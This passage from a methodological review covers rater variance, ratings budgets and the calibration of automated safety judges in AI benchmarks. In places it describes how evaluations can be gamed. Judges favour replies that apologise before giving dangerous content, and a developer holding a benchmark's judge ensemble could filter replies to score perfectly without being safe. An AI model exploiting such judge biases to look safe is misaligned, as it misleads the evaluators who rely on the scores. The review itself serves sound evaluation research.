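The plan with 50 raters does better because it uses more people, not because each item needs 50 ratings. If a larger pool shares the work evenly, the second term of the formula becomes the rater variance divided by the number of people in the pool. The table applies the formula to four plans that each use 5,000 ratings.

| Items | Ratings per item | People | Standard error |
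|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50 | 0.021 |

With 50 raters, spreading them over more items is clearly better than having them all rate the same 100. Going from 1,000 items to 5,000 adds very little, which matters if new prompts are expensive to write. A published K of 5 is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluators also report how many people did the rating. DIVE's 1,000 image pairs had about 32 ratings each, from 637 people in total.

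If every rater has to rate every item, the best number of items is roughly the square root of (item variance × total ratings / rater variance). In the example, this gives about 160 items and 31 raters, with a standard error of 0.036.

All these calculations need the variances, which evaluators rarely know in advance. Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate them. For human raters, the pilot needs enough people as well as enough items. With five people, the standard error of the estimated rater variance is about 70% of the estimate, and with 30 people it is about 26%.

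### Comparing two models

Most evaluations compare the safety of two models, which makes rater severity easier to deal with. If the same people rate both models, a strict rater raises both unsafe rates by about the same amount, so the difference between them changes little. Severity doesn't cancel out exactly with safe/unsafe labels, since a rater who labels everything unsafe will find no difference between the models.

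The raters' leanings don't cancel. Suppose one chatbot refuses dangerous requests with a lecture and another with a single sentence. A rater who finds lectures demeaning may flag more of the first chatbot's replies, and will do so however many replies there are. The variance of the gap between the models is therefore:

variance of the gap = variance of item gaps / N + variance of leanings / K + remaining variance / (N × K)

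Here an item gap is the difference between the two models' results on one prompt. A rater's leaning is how far that rater's overall gap between the models differs from the average rater's. If leanings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error with five raters rating both models is at least 2.2 points, however many prompts they rate, which is enough to hide the difference between unsafe rates of 6% and 4%. Giving each model its own panel of five would be far worse, because with the rater variance from the earlier example, differences in severity alone would produce a standard error of 8.9 points.

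*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested such arrangements on machine translation. Professional translators had marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeated study gave a consistent ranking of the systems. For English–German, having one person rate every system's translation of a document made rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations to raters at random.

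They also tried giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents. This removes the effect of differences in raters' general severity, and it helped a great deal, though usually less than having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document. That arrangement probably helps more because it also cancels a rater's reaction to a particular document, such as a strict view of how legal texts should sound. Safety evaluators can copy it by giving each rater both models' replies to the same prompt.

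If the ratings already exist and items were poorly assigned to raters, researchers can subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by the rater's standard deviation. In the translation data, this helped most when one rater had done far more work than others or when the systems' outputs weren't grouped. This method assumes the raters saw similar material, since otherwise it would also remove real differences between the items they rated.

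### What averaging repairs

Averaging several ratings makes an item's score more reliable. If one rater's ratings have a reliability (ICC) of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K ratings:

reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the definition of the ICC. With a single-rater reliability of 0.25, raters and chance contribute three units of variance for every unit of item variance. Averaging five ratings leaves the item variance at 1 and reduces the rest to 3/5, so reliability becomes 1 / 1.6, or about 0.63. It rises to about 0.89 with 25 ratings and about 0.94 with 50, so the first few extra ratings help most.

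Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on 353 pairs of words that 13 people had previously scored for similarity. The researchers recruited two new sets of raters and collected 13 scores per pair from each set. Agreement between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how agreement rose as more ratings were averaged. The formula applies to averaged scores, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, which are common in safety evaluations.

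They recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings together with that of the average. This is good advice because either a clear task or simply a large number of raters can make the average reliable. An evaluator who wants to improve the instructions needs the reliability of single ratings, while someone who uses the averaged scores needs the reliability of the average.

The unsafe rate can also be imprecise when item scores are reliable. With the variances from the earlier example, one rater's reliability is 0.42 and the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.78, which most guidelines would call good, but the unsafe rate from those five raters has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Reliability here describes how well the scores separate items from one another, and five strict raters can do that well while flagging far too many items.

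Like majority voting, averaging can't correct an error that the whole pool shares. When raters are divided, the average may describe nobody's view. For example, if half of them score an image 0 and half score it 4, the average is 2, and it is very repeatable. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised their reliability, as the formula predicts, but didn't show whose professional outlook was right.

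### Simulated evaluations

To find out how many ratings a comparison needs, researchers would ideally repeat an evaluation hundreds of times with different numbers of items and raters. Because this would be far too expensive, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated it. Their method works as follows:

1. They take a real dataset with several ratings per item and fit statistical distributions to it, describing how item averages vary and how much people disagree on each item.
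2. They generate N artificial items from these distributions, with K human ratings for each.
3. They create an ideal model A, whose answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings. Model B is slightly worse, because they shift its average answer on each item by a random amount, up to a chosen limit.
4. They score both models against the human ratings and record the difference.
5. They repeat this thousands of times. They also run a version in which the answers of A and B are mixed together, so that neither model is better.

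The second version shows how large a difference can arise by chance. The p-value is the share of these chance differences that are at least as large as the difference between the real A and B. Since the researchers know that A is better, they can also measure how often a test detects this, its power.

The "models" in these simulations are meant to reproduce human ratings, as a safety filter or an automated judge does; they aren't chatbots whose outputs people label safe or unsafe. Homan and colleagues say their method could be adapted to ratings of model outputs, but their results don't directly give the number of ratings needed to compare how often two chatbots produce unsafe outputs.

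They fitted the simulator to seven datasets, most of them about toxic, hateful or abusive text. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. With 1,000 items, model A's advantage in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the average human score) was statistically significant only with at least 25 raters per item. The table uses the Stanford Toxicity data, 107,620 social-media comments with five ratings each, to show how the smallest sufficient budget for this measure depended on the gap between the models.

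| Largest shift in model B's answers | Ratings needed | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 100 items × 100 raters |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 20 items × 100 raters |
| 0.2 | 500 | 10 items × 50 raters |

Halving the shift to be detected multiplied the required number of ratings by four or five. This roughly matches statistical theory, in which halving a standard error takes four times as much data. The required number of ratings also depended on the dataset, so no single number of raters could suit every evaluation. For a set of tweets about Brexit, none of the tested plans could detect the smallest shift, while 200 ratings were enough to detect the largest shift in another hate-speech dataset.

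Ten items are too few for a real safety evaluation, though. They are enough in the simulation because it disturbs model B in the same random way on every item, so almost any small set of items will reveal the disturbance. A real model may handle most requests well but fail badly on questions about eating disorders, for example. Finding that failure requires items on eating disorders, and a benchmark with 12 kinds of hazard needs many items of each kind.

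In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to labels such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". Their model B mixes the human distribution of answers with random noise. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with one to 500 ratings per item. With 30% noise, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for each of the five datasets on at least one measure, and the best plan usually had more than ten ratings per item. Two of the researchers conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that the usual one to five raters are often too few.

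The figure of 1,000 is encouraging but easy to misuse, because a model with 30% noise is much worse than its rival, while two leading safety filters may differ by much less. On DICES, the set of 350 chatbot conversations that every rater judged, the plan with the fewest ratings used 500, with 80 per conversation, so it covered only six conversations. The researchers haven't tested any of these plans by collecting new ratings.

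### Counting the same people more than once

Both simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, people rate many items, so the simulations overstate how much independent information the ratings contain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one. In the Toxicity data, the same group of people had rated each batch of 20 comments, so the researchers drew whole batches, then items within each batch, then raters who had worked on that batch. They compared the results with those from a method that drew raters separately for each item.

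When the method kept track of raters, detecting model A's advantage in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For mean absolute error, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000. The researchers tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the real increase for accuracy could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

On DICES, the budget for mean absolute error stayed at 1,000 ratings, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. When the researchers reduced the noise in model B from 30% to 20%, accuracy needed 25,000 ratings under the simpler method, but even 50,000 were not enough under the method that tracked people. The rater term in the variance formula explains these results, which suggest that the earlier budgets were too low. The results for large panels are only approximate, because drawing 100 raters with replacement from DICES repeats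 some people and adds no new opinions.

### Majority votes and the spread of opinion

The best way to divide a budget also depends on how the evaluator scores the models. In these studies, accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares all the answers to each item by adding up the differences between each answer's share of the human responses and its share of the model's responses.

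Suppose 60% of people would call an image unsafe. One filter answers "unsafe" 60% of the time and another 90%. Each filter's more frequent answer matches the majority, so the two score the same on accuracy. On total variation, where lower is better, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. But five raters are too few to establish the 60–40 split, because their estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 50 raters.

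For accuracy, most of those 50 ratings would be wasted. Once several people have rated an image, another rating seldom changes the majority, while a new image can reveal another difference between the filters. *Forest vs Tree* gives a second reason. Its simulated models also answer each item K times, and taking the majority of many answers removes much of model B's random noise, so B becomes about as accurate as A.

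The table shows how often model A came out ahead in simulations based on the Toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings and 20% noise.

| Ratings per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The results for accuracy are clear, though some of the fall is probably due to ties, which are common with only ten or 25 items. For total variation, the case for more raters is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Going from five ratings per item to 250 helps, but one rating on each of 2,500 items does almost as well. The confidence intervals were narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item, although the p-values were usually better with many more.

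Using more items isn't always best for accuracy either. When Pandita and colleagues resampled DICES in the later study, the best plan for accuracy had 40 ratings per conversation, whereas in the earlier simulation of the same dataset it had one. They don't explain the difference. The simulation software is public, so an evaluator with a pilot dataset would do better to run it on that dataset than to rely on a general rule.

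### The case for one rating per item

Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item, the opposite of the main recommendation in *Forest vs Tree*. They used the translation ratings to compare studies that had one rater per document with studies that had two raters per document but half as many documents, so the total number of ratings was the same. They measured stability as the probability that, if one study finds significant differences between systems, a second study puts all those pairs in the same order. Single ratings of more documents were consistently more stable in both languages.

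There is also a mathematical argument for this. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider two classifiers, such as safety filters, that label the same items. The better one is the one that more often matches the label most of the crowd would choose. If each rater gives that label with probability q, an error in the rating sometimes favours the worse filter, and the expected gap between the filters shrinks to (2q − 1) times its true size. Taking the majority of three independent ratings makes the expected gap larger by a factor of:

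1 + 2q(1 − q)

Using the majority vote of three raters instead of a single rater's label widens the measured gap by a factor of at most 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items, with one rater each, reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. If raters are right 80% of the time, for example, the majority vote widens the gap by 32%, while the extra items improve precision by 73%.

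This comparison gives only the intuition behind Dorner and Hardt's result. They prove that one rating per item is best when the budget is large enough, and they found no exception for smaller budgets in a numerical search of more than four billion cases. The conclusion may fail if unrated items are expensive, if rating errors favour the worse filter, or if the evaluator needs the filter's exact error rate and not just a ranking. They also recommend first collecting several ratings per item on a small sample to find out where people disagree and improve the instructions.

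Much of the conflict with the simulations arises because the studies have different goals. Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average score, and Dorner and Hardt rank them by agreement with a majority. *Forest vs Tree* also mostly favours single ratings when the goal is agreement with a majority. It argues for many raters when measuring the whole spread of opinion, which neither of the other studies examines. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

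The variance formula explains the translation result. Six or seven translators shared the work whether each document had one rating or two, so the second rating halved the number of documents without adding new people. The translators' disagreements also largely averaged out across documents. For English–Chinese, the correlation between two raters' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

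Other differences between the studies are harder to assess. The translators were trained professionals, and the data had at most three ratings per item, so the data can't show what 25 untrained raters would add. Riley and colleagues warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks.

Spreading ratings over more items can be the better plan even when the goal is to learn how a panel is divided. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets of emotion labels to predict the answers of a panel of annotators. A second additional label on an item helped less than half as much as the first. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper limits this finding to its own datasets. Nobody seems to have collected safety ratings under both plans to see which gives more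 repeatable results.

### When unsafe outputs are rare

The proof for safety filters doesn't apply to comparing two chatbots' unsafe rates. Filters label the same items, so when they agree on an item, the rater's label can't favour either filter. But chatbots produce different outputs, so every false alarm by the rater adds noise to one chatbot's rate.

Suppose two chatbots have true unsafe rates of 1% and 2%, and each rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, with independent errors. The evaluator can collect 3,000 ratings for each chatbot, spread over enough raters that differences in their severity matter little. The gap between the measured rates must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

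| Plan for each chatbot | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 outputs, one rating each | 0.75 points | 0.62 points | 1.2 |
| 1,000 outputs, majority of three | 0.89 points | 0.63 points | 1.4 |
| About 2,700 outputs, one rating each, plus two more if flagged | 0.76 points | 0.35 points | 2.2 |

Here three ratings per output are better than one, because the majority vote removes most of the false alarms. The third plan is much better than either, since it collects extra ratings only for outputs the first rater flagged, which are about 6% of the total. Dorner and Hardt mention that such adaptive plans could make repeated ratings more competitive, but don't analyse them.

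The third plan's weakness is that if the first rater marks an unsafe output as safe, no other rater checks it. The evaluator should therefore also send a random sample of the outputs marked safe to other raters, to estimate how many unsafe ones the first raters missed.

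## Automated judges checked against human ratings

Suppose an automated judge labels 12,000 chatbot replies and people rate 300 of them. If the judge agrees with the people on most of the 300, evaluators usually treat all 12,000 of its labels as a good substitute for human ones. Those labels may still be unreliable, because the people may make the same mistakes as the judge, the 300 replies may be easier to label than the rest, or the judge may agree with people on average but flag one chatbot's style of writing more than another's.

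### FVH-Bench: three raters and 300 images

FVH-Bench tests image generators on harmful requests, including forged records and dangerous diagrams. To check its AI judges against human ratings, Zhu and colleagues chose 60 images for each of five harmful purposes, drawn from all 11 generators. Three raters practised on ten other images, then worked alone without seeing the generators' names or the judges' scores. They scored each image from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched the prompt, how fully it showed the harmful content requested, and how well it would serve the harmful purpose. The researchers compared the raters' average scores with those of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3). The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, and the two averages differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points on a typical image.

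The paper reports how well the judges agreed with one another (correlations of 0.87 to 0.93) but not how well the raters agreed. The raters probably agreed reasonably well, because their average couldn't correlate so strongly with the judges' scores if it were mostly noise. If the raters' errors were independent of the judges', a correlation of 0.89 would require the raters' average to have a reliability of at least 0.89², or about 0.79. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that corresponds to about 0.56 for a single rater. This estimate is rough because the formula isn't meant for rank correlations. It may also be too high, because the raters and judges used the same definitions and similar scoring guides and so may have made some of the same mistakes.

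The researchers chose a sample of images from across the range of scores, which tests the whole scale but also raises the correlation. In the full benchmark, scores are bunched near the top. The average score for showing the harmful content is 4.46, and 95% of GPT Image 2's images score above 4. If the full benchmark's scores had half the spread of the sample's, a correlation of 0.92 would fall to about 0.76 even if the judges' errors stayed the same size. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations may not describe the full benchmark.

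The check provides little evidence about whether the judges score different generators fairly. It includes about 27 images from each generator, and the published correlations pool them all. If the judges scored one generator's images 0.1 points too high, the correlations would hardly change. An error of that size could reorder GPT Image 2, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, which average 4.93, 4.91 and 4.84 for showing the harmful content, but it couldn't explain the gap between these three and Wan 2.7 Image, which averages 3.68. Two of the top three generators come from OpenAI, as does one of the judges. Publishing the average difference between judges and raters for each generator would show whether this connection affects the scores.

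### AILuminate: an ensemble of judges and five grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for chatbots, judges replies with a group of AI models that Ghosh and colleagues call an ensemble. To build it, MLCommons hired two companies to label chatbot replies under its rules. Three raters labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. MLCommons fine-tuned existing safety models on these labels, then combined their outputs with those of general-purpose models. It keeps the exact models and the method of combining them secret, because a developer who had the ensemble could use it to filter a chatbot's replies and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the check against human ratings.

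MLCommons designed the ensemble to miss as few unsafe replies as possible and accepted many false alarms in exchange. Ghosh and colleagues think the ensemble's mistakes cause more uncertainty in the scores than the choice of prompts or the randomness of chatbots' replies.

The benchmark grades a chatbot by dividing its unsafe rate by a reference rate, which is the worse score of the two best-performing small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, regardless of the reference rate. Ghosh and colleagues calculate how far the ensemble's errors could move a score, and the resulting error band can span several grades.

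They argue that the problem is smaller than it looks because the ensemble also exaggerates the reference's unsafe rate, but this is only partly true. False alarms add about the same amount to both rates, so subtracting one rate from the other would nearly cancel them, but dividing one by the other doesn't. The table shows the effect for an imaginary ensemble with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97.

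| | True unsafe rate | True ratio and grade | Measured unsafe rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 1, Good | 4.8% | 1, Good |
| Chatbot A | 0.5% | 0.25, Very Good | 3.5% | 0.71, Good |
| Chatbot B | 8% | 4, Poor | 10.4% | 2.1, Fair |

False alarms push every ratio towards 1, so good chatbots look worse and bad ones look better. With this ensemble, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a reported unsafe rate of 3%, which is 30 times the limit for "Excellent". For such a chatbot to get that grade, an ensemble could wrongly flag at most 12 of the 12,000 replies.

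The human labels have weaknesses too. Ghosh and colleagues say the annotators need clearer guidelines and each reply needs more human ratings. MLCommons had Brainstorm, a mental-health lab at Stanford, examine replies about suicide and self-harm for problems an ordinary annotator might miss. An ensemble trained on ordinary annotators' labels would probably miss the same problems, and a check by similar annotators wouldn't reveal the omission.

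Error rates measured on English replies to text prompts may not hold for French, which MLCommons added to AILuminate in version 1.1 in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). They also may not hold for the separate AILuminate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which covers prompts that combine text and images (MLCommons, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*). Several leading models received ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the example above, the ensemble's errors alone are enough to turn a "Very Good" into a "Good".

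### Correcting a judge's errors

If people label some of the outputs, evaluators can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and use the Rogan–Gladen correction to work back from its flags to the true unsafe rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for both the limited number of outputs and the limited number of human labels. Translated into safety terms, the variance behind it is approximately:

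variance of the corrected rate = [f(1 − f) / n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / s + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / u] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here f is the share of outputs that the judge flags, n is the number of outputs it labels, t is the corrected unsafe rate, and s and u are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs in the human-labelled sample.

Suppose a judge flags 6.7% of 12,000 replies. On a human-labelled sample of 200 safe and 100 unsafe replies, it has a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90. The corrected unsafe rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 5.5%. An interval based only on the judge's 12,000 labels would run from 6.3% to 7.1% and exclude the corrected rate. About 98% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from having only 200 safe replies in the sample, so running the judge on more replies would hardly narrow the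 corrected interval. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels would put about ten times as many safe replies as unsafe ones in this sample.

The sample can have a different share of unsafe outputs from the full test, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both. This isn't true of some other methods. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample to the judge's overall rate of unsafe outputs. Lee and colleagues show that this gives biased results when the sample has a different share of unsafe outputs.

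Evaluators sometimes do better to skip the judge and have people label a random sample of outputs. With a true unsafe rate of 2% and the judge above, calibrating the judge takes about 3.4 times as many human labels as measuring the rate directly to the same precision. If the judge's specificity were 0.99, calibration would take about 30% fewer labels than direct measurement. This comparison leaves out the work of finding enough unsafe outputs to calibrate the judge, which is considerable when only 2% of outputs are unsafe.

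Many current judges don't meet this standard even on other tasks. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Direct human labelling was more precise than using any of the seven. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that checked one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the checker would have saved human labels in only six of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Calibrating one checker that was right 84% of the time would still have taken four times as many human labels as a direct check.

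### When the human labels are wrong too

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as true and assume that people either don't disagree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when people also make mistakes.

Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 outputs are unsafe. The human raters have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge is better than they are, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and the same specificity. The humans' errors and the judge's are independent. The expected labels are:

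| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 1,485 | 1,215 |
| Judge: safe | 1,015 | 16,285 |

An evaluator who trusts the human labels would calculate that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.59, because it flagged 1,485 of the 2,500 outputs that the humans labeled unsafe, and a specificity of 0.93. But 855 of the 1,015 apparent misses are safe outputs that the humans wrongly flagged.

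The judge flags 13.5% of the outputs. Correcting this with the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity gives 12.5%, the same unsafe rate that the humans reported. The corrected rate differs from the true rate of 10% because the correction replaces the judge's errors with the humans' errors.

The result is worse if the evaluator uses the same estimates to correct the scores of other models:

| True unsafe rate | Share the judge flags | Corrected rate |
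|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | −0.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

The true gap between the best and worst models is 18 percentage points. The gap is about 15 points in the judge's raw scores and 29 in the corrected scores, so the correction makes the comparison less accurate here. When human labels contain errors, the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity depend on how common unsafe outputs were in the human-labelled sample. The correction therefore fails for models with a different unsafe rate, even if the judge's real error rates are the same for all models.

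If the evaluator knows how often the humans are wrong, Choi and colleagues show how to recover the right answer. The humans' own rate can be corrected first, which gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%. The judge's real error rates then come from two equations:

share that both flag = human sensitivity × a + (1 − human specificity) × b

share that only the judge flags = (1 − human sensitivity) × a + human specificity × b

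Here a is the share of all outputs that are unsafe and flagged by the judge, and b is the share that are safe but flagged. In the example, the two shares on the left are 7.425% and 6.075%, so a is 9% and b is 4.5%. Since 10% of outputs are unsafe and 90% are safe, the judge's sensitivity is 9/10, or 0.90, and its false-alarm rate is 4.5/90, or 0.05.

This requires good estimates of the humans' error rates, for example from outputs that a more careful panel has labelled. The result is again sensitive to small errors in specificity. If specificity were taken to be 0.97 instead of 0.95, the estimated true rate would be 12.3%.

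The equations also assume that the judge's errors are independent of the human raters' errors, which is doubtful for a judge trained on labels from similar people. In the extreme case, the judge copies every human label and so appears perfect. The simple correction then gives 12.5% with no sign of a problem, whereas the two equations give the judge an impossible sensitivity of 158%, which would alert the evaluator. But if the judge shared only some of the raters' errors, the result could be wrong and still look reasonable.

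One human label per output generally isn't enough to determine the true rate unless the raters' error rates are known. A human-reported rate of 12.5% could equally come from perfect raters when the true rate is 12.5% or from the raters in this example when the true rate is 10%. Choi and colleagues suggest repeated ratings or expert adjudication, while Lee and colleagues accept that, for subjective questions, it may be necessary to estimate the spread of human opinions instead.

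### Why average agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison

A judge can agree with people because it rewards features that usually accompany safe replies. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse dangerous requests, so a judge that simply rewarded apologies would often be right. But it would also reward a chatbot that apologised and then gave the dangerous answer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 AI models from around 2024 as safety judges. Each judge saw two replies to the same prompt and chose the safer one or declared a tie. Across 2,303 pairs, the judges' rates of agreement with the final human verdict, usually a majority of three trained annotators, ranged from 62% to 71%. On self-harm, none reached 60%. Some of the disagreement may be because the annotators' training included much more detailed guidance than the judges received.

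The researchers then paired replies with copies that began with an added apology. In one example, the apology came before a list of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The copies were no safer than the originals, so the right answer was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copies' share of wins exceeded the originals' by 97 percentage points. Most of the other judges also favoured apologies, although Command R favoured the originals.

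The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different chatbots, but still large enough to change a ranking. Adding apologies to one chatbot's replies raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and lowered it by 8 with Command R. Changing the order of the replies shifted win rates by up to 29 points. Making replies wordier without changing their meaning had almost no effect.

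Agreement with people didn't predict how much these features affected a judge. Command R Plus had one of the two lowest agreement rates, 62%, but apologies changed its results by only one point. GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time, and apologies changed its results by 13 points. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less affected than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still changed its results. Newer judges may do better, and the test can be repeated on them without new human ratings.

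These biases matter most when models differ in style. For two models A and B, with false alarms and misses measured as shares of each model's outputs:

error in the measured gap = (A's false alarms − A's misses) − (B's false alarms − B's misses)

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, both have a true unsafe rate of 2%. A judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies from each, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's safe replies and 8% of B's, perhaps because B describes dangers in more detail when it warns about them. A's measured rate is 6.7% and B's is 9.6%. The judge's overall accuracy is about 93%, so it would look good in a human check that pooled the two chatbots. Correcting both scores with the pooled error rates would widen the gap between them, giving 0.2% for A and 3.8% for B.

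Crayton found signs of such uneven errors in the study of chatbots that answered questions about things that don't exist. The automated scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. With only 48 replies per prompt, chance could explain much of that range. A larger check on 300 matched cases compared a neutral prompt with one that expressed confidence in the chatbot's knowledge. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points when measured by the scorer, but by only 2.3 points when measured by the AI reference rater, and the smaller increase could easily have been due to chance. For another pair of prompts, the two measurements were almost identical, at −16.3 and −16.7 points, so the overall F1 score could not be used to tell which comparison was reliable.

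Judges may do even worse when testers try to get around a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels from such tests and found that the judges often performed little better than chance.

### What a human check should report

Before readers can rely on a judge's scores, they need to know:

- who the human raters were, which policy they applied, how many of them rated each output, and how often they agreed before any discussion;
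- how often the raters' labels were wrong, according to a more careful panel that labelled some of the same outputs, if the task was to apply a policy;
- how the evaluators chose the sample, including how heavily they favoured difficult or unsafe outputs;
- how many outputs from each model the judge and the raters both called unsafe, only the judge did, only the raters did, and neither did (or, for numerical scores, the average difference between judge and raters for each model);
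- the corrected difference between the models, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the human labels;
- whether an added apology or a change in the order of the replies alters the judge's verdicts;
- which version of the judge and which instructions the evaluators used.

Crayton argues that a judge must be validated again whenever the judge, its instructions or the mix of models changes. A company that updates its judge therefore can't rely on an earlier check against human ratings.

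Reporting results for each model requires a much larger sample than most evaluators collect. People would have to label about 1,050 safe outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge wrongly flags 5% of one model's safe outputs and 8% of another's. A check of 300 outputs spread over 11 models can only support claims about large differences. If two models have similar scores, it makes more sense to concentrate the human ratings on those two.

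## What rater variation does to the validity of a benchmark

A benchmark's scores may not support the claim that one model is safer than another, even if its raters agree closely and its automated judge reproduces their labels well. The raters may have answered a different question from the one readers care about, or the ranking may depend on how the evaluators turned the ratings into a score.

### Construct and external validity

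Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure, which here is safety as the benchmark defines it. This definition comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with harmlessness. Just over half of the 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with an average Brennan–Prediger coefficient of 0.52.

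In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, raters gave incomplete or misdirected actions a separate label unless the actions were themselves unsafe. This kept incompetence from being counted as safety, as when an agent tries to send a threatening message but does no harm because it presses the wrong button.

Researchers can also check a benchmark's validity by comparing it with other benchmarks, an approach that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Two toxicity benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and each should correlate less with benchmarks that measure something else (discriminant validity). If a toxicity score mostly follows models' general ability, it is probably measuring that ability rather than toxicity.

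External validity concerns whether a result holds in real use. Yu and colleagues give an example using AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of its requests and Claude 3 Haiku 82.7%, so Opus looked slightly safer. But requests for sexual content are much more common in real use than the other harmful requests they examined, and Opus refused only 68.8% of requests for sexual content, compared with 80.6% for Haiku. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates on these requests by estimates of how common they are, the expected frequency of failures was 1.85% for Opus and 1.15% for Haiku. The estimates are rough, and refusing isn't always the safest reply, but a model that looks slightly safer on the benchmark could easily be less safe in use.

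A benchmark has less construct validity if its raters' idea of harm differs from the benchmark's definition, and less external validity if their views differ from those of the people who will use the product.

### Why reliability is necessary but not sufficient

Researchers often say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, shows what this means for correlations:

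observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose an evaluator compares chatbots' unsafe rates on a benchmark with the rates at which their users later report harm. The true correlation is 0.70, the benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.5, and the report rates have a reliability of 0.8. The evaluator will observe a correlation of 0.70 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.44. The benchmark will seem to account for 20% of the variation in reported harm, although without measurement error it would account for 49%.

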